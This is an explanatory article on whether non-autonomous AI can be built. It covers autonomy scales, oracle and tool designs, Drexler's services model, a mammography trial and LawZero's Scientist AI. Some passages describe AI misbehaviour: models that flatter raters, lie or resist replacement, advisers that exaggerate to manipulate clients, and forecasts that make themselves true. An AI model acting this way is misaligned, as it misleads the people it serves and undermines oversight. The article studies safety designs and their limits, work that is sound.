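# Non-autonomous AI: whether it can be built, and whether developers are trying to build it

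## What autonomy means in an AI system and how it is graded

Non-autonomous AI answers questions, makes predictions or gives advice, but leaves the decision to act to a person. For example, it could draft a letter for its user to send, but would not send the letter itself. Researchers have proposed such systems mainly as a way to use very capable AI without giving it control over events.

It is easy to confuse whether anyone can build a useful non-autonomous system with whether developers are trying to, and with whether such a system would stay non-autonomous in daily use or people would hand it one decision after another. The answers can differ. A design may be feasible even if nobody pays for it, and a company may build a non-autonomous system in good faith that customers later connect to their bank accounts. Developers here are the companies and researchers who program and train AI systems,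 not the businesses and people who use them.

### Model, scaffold and agent

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers are set by training on data rather than by hand. On its own, a large language model only takes in text and produces more text. Whatever happens next depends on other software.

The scaffold is ordinary program code around the model. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an explainer for the French data protection authority, describes how the two usually work together. The scaffold sends the model a user's request along with a description of the available tools, such as a web search or a mailbox. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in the details. The scaffold treats that text as a command, runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating the loop until the job is finished.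 Without the loop, the same model can only produce text for somebody to read.

A system that works this way is an agent. It pursues a goal through a series of actions, choosing each based on what the last one did. Training matters as well as scaffolding. In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs or actions, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes only at the end of a long task, training reinforces whole chains of actions that reach the end.

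Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" and compared two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is about how little the user has to do, and Anthropic's is about what controls the program. The two main ways of grading autonomy differ in the same way.

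### Capability, agency, autonomy and permission

Arguments about autonomous AI often use one word for four properties. Capability is what a system can do. Agency is whether it pursues goals. Autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Permission is what its owner allows it to do.

Capability and autonomy are separate properties, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. A model that can prove hard theorems has enormous capability but next to no autonomy if it runs only when a mathematician types a question and its proof has no effect until the mathematician uses it. A thermostat can do only one thing, but it does it all winter without anyone deciding when the boiler should come on. Agency also seems to come in degrees. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that a thermostat counts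 as an agent under the traditional definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Whether it pursues a goal is more doubtful. It keeps the room at twenty degrees, but it cannot look for another way to do so if the boiler breaks, and most people would say that the goal belongs to the householder.

Some writers use "agency" differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the tools a system can use. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses the word for what a system can perceive and affect. In that sense, software that runs unattended in the background with only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy.

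Permission is the property of autonomy that people most often forget. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an employee who knows how to do a job but still needs a signature before starting. Zheng, Dong and colleagues work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and they describe two systems there that operate one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and finish a repair alone, but a supervisor approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but it only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Both cases show the company deliberately limiting a capable system, but two cases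 from one company are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a system's capability grade sets the highest level of freedom that its owner may give it, and systems with the lowest grade may run only when a person calls on them. Oddly, this would rule out a thermostat, which has little capability but runs on its own. They rightly accept that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tight scope, but their table of levels doesn't allow for this.

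### Grading by the user's role

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines to the car industry's levels of driving automation. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role left to the user.

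An *operator* directs the work, and the system helps on request. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the system and can edit its work or take over at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and feedback while the system leads, and may be unable to take over directly. An *approver* hears from the system only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs a password or reaches an action that requires a signature. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

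Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They support this with a thought experiment comparing two versions of a system. Both have the same model, tools and computer, and both receive a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In the operator version, the user searches and reads, while the system suggests queries and summarises pages on request. In the observer version, the system plans the research, downloads datasets, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report.

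The argument is convincing for lowering autonomy, since a developer can make even a very able system stop and wait, but it is weaker for raising it. Anyone can leave a poor system alone with a hard job, but few would want the result, so capability limits which levels are worth choosing. Capability also affects the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy. A tester first runs the agent without help and rates it observer-level if it passes a set threshold. If it fails, the tester offers approvals, then advice, then closer involvement, and the least help that gets it past the threshold determines its level. An incompetent agent that never consulted anybody would therefore get a low autonomy grade because it failed alone.

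### Grading by control of the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale of autonomy on the code rather than the user. The scale grades how far the model's output determines what the program does next.

| Type of system | What the model determines | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
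| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | What functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to go on | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the program then runs | Nothing |

An inspector can apply this scale by reading the program, without watching anybody use it. But the scale doesn't measure how much the user decides. A multi-step agent that waits for a clerk's consent before every step ranks one rung from the top, although the clerk decides everything that happens. A router that reads customers' complaints and, without anyone's approval, either issues a refund or closes the case ranks near the bottom. The research assistant in Feng and colleagues' thought experiment can execute code at all five of their levels, so even versions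 that the user closely controls would rank high on this scale. For non-autonomous AI, the user's role is the better guide, because the issue is whether a person decides before anything happens.

### One invoice system at five levels

Suppose a firm receives a few hundred invoices a month and has a system that can read email, look up purchase orders, write to the accounts and instruct the bank. The model and tools stay the same throughout the example. A supplier bills €1,450, and the system misreads the amount as €14,500.

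When the clerk is the operator, they open the invoice and ask for the amount, and the system fills it in. The clerk then decides what to pay and makes the payment. If the system gets the amount wrong, the error is in front of the clerk who just asked for it, and correcting it takes seconds.

As a collaborator, the clerk splits the pile with the system. The system matches routine invoices to orders and drafts the entries, while the clerk handles the disputed ones and can rewrite any draft. Both make decisions and do some of the work, but the clerk still releases the money. A wrong draft may now go unnoticed for a while because the clerk is busy with other invoices. If someone finds it before payment day, they only have to edit it.

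When the clerk becomes a consultant, the system plans and makes the week's payments, pausing to ask which suppliers the firm wants to keep happy or whether an early-payment discount is worth taking. The clerk can comment and request changes. But none of those questions is about the misread figure, so the clerk may answer them all well and still miss the error. The firm would then have to recover €13,050 from a supplier.

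With the clerk as approver, the system chooses and pays by itself, except where the firm has told it to stop for approval, for example at payments above €10,000 and at any change of bank details. It stops at the €14,500 payment, and the clerk, who sees it beside the original invoice, has a fair chance of catching the error. If the system had misread €145 as €1,450, it would have paid without the clerk's review because the amount is below the limit.

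Approval makes a bad payment less likely but no easier to reverse. Safin and Balta count payments among the actions that are hard to undo, and insist that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. A firm that wants to lower the stakes can instead change the action, by having the system prepare pending payments that a clerk can amend before the bank receives them.

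When the clerk is an observer, the system chooses and makes the payments itself, and the clerk reads the log afterwards. If the misreading comes from that supplier's page layout, it will recur on each new invoice until someone notices. The clerk can then stop the error only by switching the system off, which also stops the correct payments. At this level, much of the fault lies with whoever decided that nobody needed to check payments before they were made. Zheng and colleagues similarly treat failures at their own top level as gaps in accountability and governance.

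Two common phrases describe the clerk's position. Lassiter and Bent reproduce their definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. A *human in the loop* must approve an action before the system proceeds, while a *human on the loop* can step in to stop a system that otherwise acts by itself. A system with less autonomy than these provides only "human support", meaning that it recommends an action and the person decides whether to take it. A system with more autonomy than these has no human involvement. One product can combine several of these arrangements. At the approver level, payments above €10,000 have a human in the loop, while smaller ones have at most a human on the loop. The invoice system is non-autonomous as long as every payment waits for a clerk, and stops being so once the firm lets some payments through without approval. Wagner, Kuebler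 and Zalnieriute use the phrase more broadly in *Humans in the loop*, applying it to any design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration.

### Cases that the scales grade badly

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. An invoice agent that sends its payments to a second AI for approval would therefore rate as approver-level even if no person was involved.

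Other scales mix autonomy with good judgement. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes a scale from zero to five, on which an agent reaches level three only if it can decide when to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves at level two on this scale, because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. The grade is therefore misleading as a measure of danger, since poor judgement lowers it but makes an agent more dangerous.

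A presentation by the OECD (2022) gives credit-scoring systems medium autonomy, with a human on the loop, although they only forecast whether a borrower will repay and take no action themselves. The grade makes sense only if it covers the bank's procedure as well as the software. If the bank rejects applicants with low scores unless an employee objects, the forecast works as a decision.

The hardest case to grade is a system whose advice people always follow. Suppose the firm requires approval for every payment, and the clerk approves all four hundred each month without opening one. The design includes a human in the loop. However, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that under European data protection guidelines a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies a machine's output without any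 actual influence on the result. The firm couldn't detect this by examining the program or the approval button. It would have to check how often the clerk refuses a payment, and even a record with no refusals could mean either that the clerk was careless or that the system made no mistakes that month.

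## Systems that answer, advise or do one bounded job

The invoice system was able to pay suppliers without asking, so only the firm's choice could keep it non-autonomous. Several researchers have proposed building the restriction into the system instead, so that it has no means of acting, or no reason to. The earliest of these proposals came before chatbots, in debates about hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people.

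### An AI that only answers questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A person decides what to do with the answer. For example, a hospital manager could ask which of two treatments would save more patients, and the oracle would have no way to order either.

Even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges, according to Armstrong and colleagues, who examine methods of controlling an oracle. A machine that only talks may still need such controls because "take no actions" is hard to define, and answering is itself an action. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that oracles inevitably affect the world through what their clients do, so the distinction between an oracle and an agent can be unclear. A rule against having any effect on the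 world would forbid every useful answer, since an answer that changes nobody's behaviour is worthless. If the rule made an exception for effects that come through the reader, it would permit an answer written to make the reader do something in particular.

The rule also has to cover what the oracle may do before it answers. To answer a question about rainfall, it might search the web, rent more computers or email a meteorologist. Most users would allow the search and hesitate over the email, yet both are messages from one computer to another. Engineers can avoid having to define "action" by listing the permitted connections, such as a keyboard, a screen and a fixed store of data. But the list doesn't limit what the text on the screen may persuade somebody to do.

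### Karnofsky's tool AI

An oracle has a motive to persuade only if it wants something. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that a very capable AI need not want anything. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to that institute, a charity that worked on making advanced AI safe. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent and neglected the alternative, which he called a tool.

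Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, and the software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky said a tool differs from an agent in the last step of the program. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can therefore replace the execution with a display. The resulting program contains no instruction to increase that quantity in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

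Karnofsky answered the worry about data collection in the same way. The tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it displays a recommendation that explains why and how to collect it, and a person decides whether to do so. Others had objected that advanced AI would come from programs that rewrite themselves, and that such programs would end up as agents. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool.

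### Yudkowsky's reply

Later that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that most of the difficulty lay in the parts of the short program written in plain English. To be useful for hard problems, he argued, the program would have to understand what the user wants, model the world, search for a plan and explain the result, and Karnofsky had not shown how to do any of these safely.

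Outside very simple problems, no computer can score every possible action, so the program must use shortcuts in its search, and the plan it finds will depend on those shortcuts as well as on P. Explaining the plan is harder still. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and its user asks why, the complete answer is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky's other example was a machine that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. The user would still formally make the decision, but would have to take the plan on trust.

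If the designers then require plans that people can understand, the program must choose its words according to their predicted effect on the reader. Yudkowsky thought this could lead to manipulation. In a commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain and close. Although the machine has produced only text, the patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer scores well because the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate.

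This objection works against some tools and not others. Google Maps draws its chosen route by a fixed rule, and the score doesn't depend on how the driver feels about the drawing. The patient's case requires a program that chooses its explanation based on what the reader will do next. But a plan with a million steps can't be shown in full, so something has to select the dozen worth mentioning, and a poor selection can mislead even if nothing in the program favours deception. Today's chatbots also differ from Google Maps because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards wording that people like.

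In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky pointed out that programmers had often built displays that made complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was far too simple to be a guide to machines as complex as a human brain. Karnofsky also held that practically all ordinary software can run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most code acts without first offering a person a suggestion, as when computers reallocate memory, cars correct skids and trading programs place orders. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. Karnofsky may be right that most programs could be made to wait for a person's approval, but that is weak evidence that people would want them to.

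A plan is as risky as an action if the user can neither understand it nor test it. A laboratory can make a protein that a machine recommends and measure its shape without following the machine's reasoning, and a failed test wastes some money and time. Testing can replace understanding when a trial is cheap, contained and repeatable. A government could not run such a trial of an equally obscure plan for reorganising its banks, so approving the plan would be much like letting the machine carry it out.

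### Many services in place of one general agent

Drexler, writing at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, and questioned whether anyone needed a single machine that could do everything. The main example is translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of law, chemistry and psychology, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge at translation. The user decides whether to publish the result.

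In engineering design, one component discusses with the client what to build, another turns the discussion into a technical specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. People choose a design before anyone builds it. Drexler argues that their involvement adds value, since the purpose of the work is to find out what people want and supply it. The collection of services as a whole could become as capable as a general agent, because one of the services would develop new ones.

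A bounded service can still be autonomous. Drexler counts the planning and perception software in self-driving cars as services, and also allows for agents that each do a limited task. Like the thermostat, such an agent does a narrow job without a person's approval. The services model limits how much any one system does, but a system is non-autonomous only if a person stands between its output and any effect on the world.

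Drexler proposes to discourage AI advisory services from manipulating people by changing what their training rewards. For example, an adviser might propose a plan that would save a firm €100,000 if the firm adopted it and nothing otherwise. Suppose an accurate description persuades the firm half the time, and an exaggerated one persuades it 90% of the time. An adviser scored on actual savings would then average €50,000 with the accurate description and €90,000 with the exaggerated one. Drexler would instead score the adviser on how much the plan saves if the firm accepts it. Both descriptions would then score €100,000, so the adviser would gain nothing by exaggerating.

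The arithmetic is right, but the score removes only the reward for manipulation. It doesn't penalize exaggeration, so accuracy needs a separate reward. *V* is also hard to estimate in practice. If developers look only at firms that took the advice, an adviser can improve its score by appealing to firms that would have done well anyway. A larger problem, which Drexler concedes, is that developers compete for customers. If they measure success by demand, the most appealing advice can win even if it is harmful.

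Four years after publishing *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler reviewed it in light of later developments. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one large language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This partly supported the report's argument, because the models had acquired broad knowledge with little or no learning through action and without goals of their own. But Drexler had also argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. In the review, Drexler accepts that language models have significantly, though not decisively, weakened that argument, and describes the development of general agents as likely. Drexler still recommends "open agencies", in which separate systems have distinct roles, over single powerful agents.

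The services model looks less accurate as a forecast than it once did, but developers can still use it as a design. A company can easily set up a general model to do nothing but translate. Unlike a system built only for translation, the general model keeps its other abilities, and its owner can widen its job by changing the instructions.

### Aguirre's case for tools

If general agents are likely by default, keeping AI non-autonomous requires a decision not to build them. Aguirre (2025) argues for that decision in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. He sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that developers should not build systems that have all three to a high degree. He would allow most others, which he calls Tool AI.

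The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of tools that have one property each. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. A system with two of the properties is more useful but riskier, and needs much more careful management. Aguirre's category of tool AI is broader than Karnofsky's because it includes systems like the auction bot, which commits its owner's money without asking and is therefore autonomous in any ordinary sense.

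Aguirre sets two conditions for keeping people in control of these tools, whatever their inputs and outputs. People must be closely involved in what the system does and must not delegate the key decisions to it. Where it acts by itself, its developers must guarantee the limits of its actions, giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already publish such estimates. For AI, Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs that a program has certain properties, for instance that a person can always shut it down. Such proofs are currently possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. A proof that a person can always shut the system down would also not show that its advice was honest.

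Aguirre's case also depends on how much people would lose without general agents. Aguirre expects them to lose surprisingly little, because physicists and medical researchers with powerful tools could do most of what people hope for from autonomous AI. Some cures would come later, which Aguirre calls "a real cost", but Aguirre argues that humanity can wait until general agents are safe and that almost everyone will still benefit. The later cures would not help people who die of those diseases in the meantime. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Aguirre thinks humanity would probably lose control of general agents, and a reader who finds this far-fetched will reasonably think the delay is not worth it.

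Aguirre doesn't present tools as safe in themselves. The chapter's answer to whether people could manage very powerful ones is "a clear...maybe", and Aguirre warns of help with chemical weapons, impersonation, lost jobs and personalised persuasion. All of these can happen even when a person makes every decision, because that person may intend the harm. Aguirre's remedies are mostly rules for people and companies rather than design features. In the chapter, they include legal liability for developers whose systems impersonate people, and strong restrictions on which systems developers may release to the public. Aguirre again argued for liability and limits on access, along with international cooperation, in a podcast from the Future of Life Institute.

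### A model that predicts the shapes of proteins

Existing narrow systems are firmer evidence than arguments about future machines. AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, does the kind of prediction in Yudkowsky's cancer example. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function depends heavily on how the chain folds. AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms, with a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence in each part of the chain.

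AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure, and people do the rest. A biologist chooses the protein, decides whether to trust a region with a low confidence score and, if the answer matters enough, measures the real structure in a laboratory. People also decide whether to design a drug around the structure, and any such drug has to go through trials and regulatory review before it reaches patients. AlphaFold is very capable, since no biologist could work out these structures by inspecting the sequence, but it has almost no autonomy. It is useful because it makes predictions that people can compare with experiments, and the ability to act on those predictions would add little.

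### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is a harder test, because a wrong decision can injure somebody within months. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared this practice with AI-supported screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to screening without it, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

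Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI support was no worse on this measure, but they did not establish that it was better.

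These figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without, while about 82 and 93, respectively, appeared before the next screening. So AI support found about 80 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval, and that difference could be chance. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have surfaced years later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that AI support finds more cancers, but weaker evidence of how much the women benefited.

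The AI had two jobs and was more autonomous in the second. It helped radiologists detect cancers, but they still read the images, so for diagnosis it was an adviser. It also sorted the examinations, sending some to one radiologist and others to two, and nobody had to approve each sorting decision before it took effect. For sorting, the AI is a router on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, and people are observers on the scale based on the user's role.

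Most of the saving in labour comes from the sorting. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* cites earlier results from the trial in which radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. If every examination would otherwise have had two readings, close to nine in ten had only one. A woman whose cancer the AI wrongly rated as low-risk therefore had one radiologist who might notice it instead of two, though the results suggest that the sorting was worthwhile overall. A fully non-autonomous version, in which the AI marked suspicious areas and two radiologists still read everything, would have lost most of the saving. The trial didn't test that version, so it can't show whether the extra detection depended on the sorting.

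AlphaFold and the diagnostic half of the Swedish system show that narrow non-autonomous AI works and can be valuable, but they are much weaker evidence about general systems. AlphaFold outputs atomic positions, and the Swedish system marks mammograms. These models stay within their jobs partly because their outputs are useless for anything else, such as sending an email or instructing a bank. A general language model produces text, which a person can read as an explanation or a scaffold can run as a command. Keeping it non-autonomous therefore requires either an owner who never connects it to such a scaffold or a different way of training it, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are attempting with Scientist AI.

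## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals in the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build it. People could ask it about almost anything, and each output would be a single probability, which is even simpler than AlphaFold's outputs. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

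Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most complete description of Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They also prove an upper bound on the chance of training a dangerous version, provided certain assumptions hold. They want to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences, whereas earlier work on oracles was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence once it had been built.

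### How models acquire goals nobody gave them

In an open letter to other researchers, Bengio (2026) recalls playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. The release of ChatGPT made that position too uncomfortable to keep. He now thinks much of the danger comes from how developers train their models.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces this behaviour to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate human writing. Because people write to persuade, sell and get their way, the model also learns to reproduce the patterns of people pursuing goals. It then undergoes reinforcement learning, based partly on human ratings, which reward pleasing answers. If raters score encouragement for a fatally flawed business plan above criticism, training makes encouragement more common, even though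 nobody asked for flattery. Bengio and colleagues call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in the system's answers.

This explanation is most convincing for flattery, where the reward is easy to connect with the behaviour. Self-preservation is harder to explain. A model that resists replacement could be imitating characters who want to live, or training could have reinforced the behaviour because a system that keeps running completes more tasks. Bengio offers explanations like these as hypotheses.

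*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into the actions open to a system, its preferences about what happens, and its intelligence. It proposes a system with a great deal of intelligence, few available actions and almost no preferences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a preference can be created. A program that learns to sort cases purely by matching the records has no preference, but it acquires one if its developer gives one category double weight. A hospital might want that for X-rays, where missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. In Scientist AI, the preference would instead go into separate code that people could read, which would decide what to do with the AI's estimate.

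### Keeping claims apart from facts

Before training, Bengio and colleagues would rewrite the data in a process they call contextualization. They would treat direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements as factual observations. Nearly everything else would become a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. That record is true, but the predictor still has to judge from all the evidence whether the Earth does accelerate upward.

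The method also handles text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because it is true that somebody said it. The predictor can therefore learn when people greet, beg or threaten one another without learning to do these things itself. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat it. Each rewritten copy would instead be mostly evidence about the people who wrote the sentence.

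But outside science, almost every record would be a communication act, so the predictor might get little practice in judging facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor to estimate, during training, whether each reported claim is true. They expect this to work because one fact can explain many reports. For example, thousands of travellers' accounts of a mountain, in a dozen languages, are easiest to explain if the mountain exists.

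They treat this as an assumption for experiments to check, and it looks safer for claims about mountains than for claims that people have a shared motive to believe. If nearly every source repeats a flattering story about a national hero, the records may fit "the story is true" and "people like the story" about equally well. The predictor should then give a probability that reflects this uncertainty, even if users want a verdict.

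### The predictor and the explainer

The predictor, written *Q*, learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true after combining an initial estimate with the evidence. Suppose general knowledge about bridges gives a 10% chance, called the prior, that a town's bridge closed last Monday. The data contain a closure notice from the council, which would post one 95% of the time if the bridge closed and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it stayed open. Out of 1,000 such Mondays, the bridge would close on 100, producing 95 notices, and stay open on 900, producing nine. So 95 of the 104 notices would be correct, and the posterior is about 91%.

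Fifty websites that copy the notice automatically should not change this figure, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true. The predictor can learn this from records of who said what and where they got it. The target is P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where P_0 is the prior, D_n is the dataset of n records, y is the statement in question and x is whatever the user asks the predictor to assume.

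Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on the answer's effects. It can still be wrong if the data are poor. Nobody can calculate it exactly for such broad questions, since that would mean weighing every possible explanation of the whole dataset. The design therefore uses a training score that reaches zero only when *Q* matches the posterior on every question. How to approximate the posterior efficiently is still an open problem.

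A second component, the explainer, proposes reasons for the predictor to evaluate. Suppose a researcher asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the explainer proposes that it blocks a certain enzyme. The predictor gives that a 70% chance. It also estimates an 80% chance that the drug works if it blocks the enzyme, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the drug works is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. The researcher can see the proposed reason and test in a laboratory whether the drug blocks the enzyme.

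Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for this component to sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral predictor judges them. That is probably slightly too permissive, because *Q* only approximates the posterior, so raising some reasons and omitting others could shift the combined answer. If *Q* matched the posterior exactly, the answer would be the same whichever reasons the explainer proposed. Yudkowsky's worry about who selects the few lines of a plan that people see therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because the explainer isn't rewarded for persuading anyone.

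### Withholding dangerous answers

A scaffold releases the predictor's answers after a check called the guardrail. The guardrail uses the predictor to compare the probability of a listed harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if it releases nothing. In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the statement is true. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing that estimate would cause harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

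Bengio and colleagues measure the risk an answer adds by the change in log-odds, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 42. The scaffold withholds the answer when the increase in log-odds reaches a threshold, α.

This measure can rank a smaller increase in risk above a larger one. An increase from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 100, but an increase from 10% to 50% multiplies them by only nine. A threshold of 20 would block an answer that caused the first increase and release one that caused the second, which adds 40 percentage points of risk. Designers could choose a much lower threshold, but they would then withhold more answers that are nearly harmless.

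Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of the same harm by 5%, and the increases compounded, the odds would be about 130 times as high. The design therefore has a second limit, A_safe, for the whole series of answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that a series can exceed this limit even if every answer passes its own check, so anyone using the system would have to establish separately that the two limits are compatible. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That would be false for a doctor who urgently needs to know whether two drugs are safe together, and they leave such cases for separate analysis.

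### Training without feedback from consequences

Training is consequence-invariant if it never favours one predictor over another because of the effects that releasing its answers would have. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance that a certain bank will fail. This rule applies to possible kinds of feedback as follows.

| Feedback on the estimate | May training use it? |
|---|---|
| It disagrees with what the existing records support | Yes |
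| Customers or raters liked it | No |
| The bank survived after its release | No |
| It proved accurate after its release | No |
| The bank's fate enters a larger dataset for a later training run | Yes, as an ordinary record |

Rewarding accuracy after release is banned, even though accuracy is the aim, because a published forecast can cause what it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail by frightening its customers into withdrawing their money. Rewarding the forecast for coming true would reinforce forecasts that make themselves true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The same rule forbids developers from saving several versions of the predictor and keeping whichever did best in use.

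The predictor can still forecast consequences. Training may penalise it for wrongly predicting what would happen after a release, as long as its predictions are scored against evidence already in the dataset. Only the guardrail and scaffold use such forecasts to avoid harm, and they follow rules written by people.

Bengio and colleagues also state this mathematically. Swapping heads and tails for every fair coin tossed in the future leaves the past unchanged, and the prior assigns the swapped futures the same probability as the originals. A consequence-invariant training score must therefore stay the same when heads and tails are also swapped in the predictor's answers. A score that rewarded the predictor for causing heads would change, so it would not be consequence-invariant. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry.

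To show what this prevents, they describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's published forecasts. A predictor with the symmetry cannot drive the number to +10 from every starting point, because any push towards +10 on one side requires an equal push towards −10 on the other. It could still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection the rule gives therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse. They also say the property is hard to confirm from a system's answers.

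An inspector could more easily check the training program for forbidden feedback, but the people running it would also have to avoid selecting predictors by their effects on the world. If a company compares two finished predictors by how many customers renew their subscriptions, and trains the next one in the same way as the winner, those effects influence training again. A non-profit may find it easier than a business to resist selecting predictors this way.

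### The safety bound

Training starts from a network with random settings, and even a well-designed process might produce a bad predictor. The theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous with respect to a specified harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than A_safe.

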